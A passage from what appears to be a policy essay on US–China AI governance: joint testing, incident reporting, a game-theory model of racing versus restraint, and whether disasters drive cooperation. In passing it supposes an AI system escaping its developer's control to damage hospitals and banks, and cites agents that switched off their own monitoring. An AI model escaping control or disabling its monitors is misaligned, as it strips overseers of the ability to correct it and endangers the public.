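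Joint tests would have to be frequent, because results go out of date within months. They would also be most informative about publicly available models, which may behave differently from the strongest ones. The scientists would need an official mandate. The experts who met in Geneva in 1958 had one, and the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests. Bessent hopes the two governments will exchange good testing practice, which would fall well short of a joint experiment but could lead to one.

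More science may not produce more agreement if the United States and China each listen only to a body that the other avoids. Scientists from both countries sit on the UN panel, which plans a full report for 2027, but Washington opposes the panel. China is meanwhile building up its own proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Brookings.

### Is a disaster needed?

A pessimist could argue that none of this evidence will move governments until a disaster happens, and history offers some support. Five months after Chernobyl, the Soviet Union and its rivals agreed to report nuclear accidents. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after nearly going to war over Cuba. Leaders may find a catastrophe that voters have seen harder to ignore than a warning from scientists.

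Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone could point to a wave of deaths, whereas Chernobyl led only to a narrow duty to warn and help other countries. Disasters seem to make governments act faster, but it is less clear that they make governments accept expensive limits.

A disaster could also speed up the race. After Hiroshima showed what an atomic bomb could do, Stalin hurried his own programme. The response to an AI disaster would depend largely on whom people blamed. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and damaged hospitals and banks in both countries, the two governments would have a common problem. If one government believed the other had launched the same system as a weapon, it would probably build up its own. Investigators might struggle to tell an accident from an attack in the first days, when leaders would have to respond.

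Even without a disaster, evidence that AI is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful. The two-state game can include this effect. Let *g* be what a state gains by racing alone, which is also what it loses if only its rival races, and let *p* be the chance of disaster. Restraint then makes sense if the state's confidence that its rival will also hold back, *q*, is at least *g*/(10*p*). With *g* at 3 and *p* at 0.4, the state needs 75% confidence. Suppose new evidence doubles the state's estimate of *p* to 0.8. If its estimate of *g* stays the same, it needs only 37.5% confidence. If that estimate doubles too, it still needs 75%.

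A demonstration that AI doubles the speed of research, or breaks into well-defended software, should raise both the danger from AI and the value of winning the race to build it. Evidence that developers can't control their most capable models should raise the danger but lower the value of winning, since the winner might not be able to direct what it has built. A government might still conclude that its own engineers would be better at controlling these models, and race with more confidence than it should.

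Governments can influence how they would interpret an accident by agreeing beforehand what to report and how to investigate it. Some domestic rules already cover parts of this. Chinese guidance sorts AI security incidents into four levels of severity, and California requires companies to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the United States and China used a common severity scale for their incident channel, they could practise on small failures, such as the agents that switched off their own monitoring, before they had to decide under pressure whether a large one was an attack.
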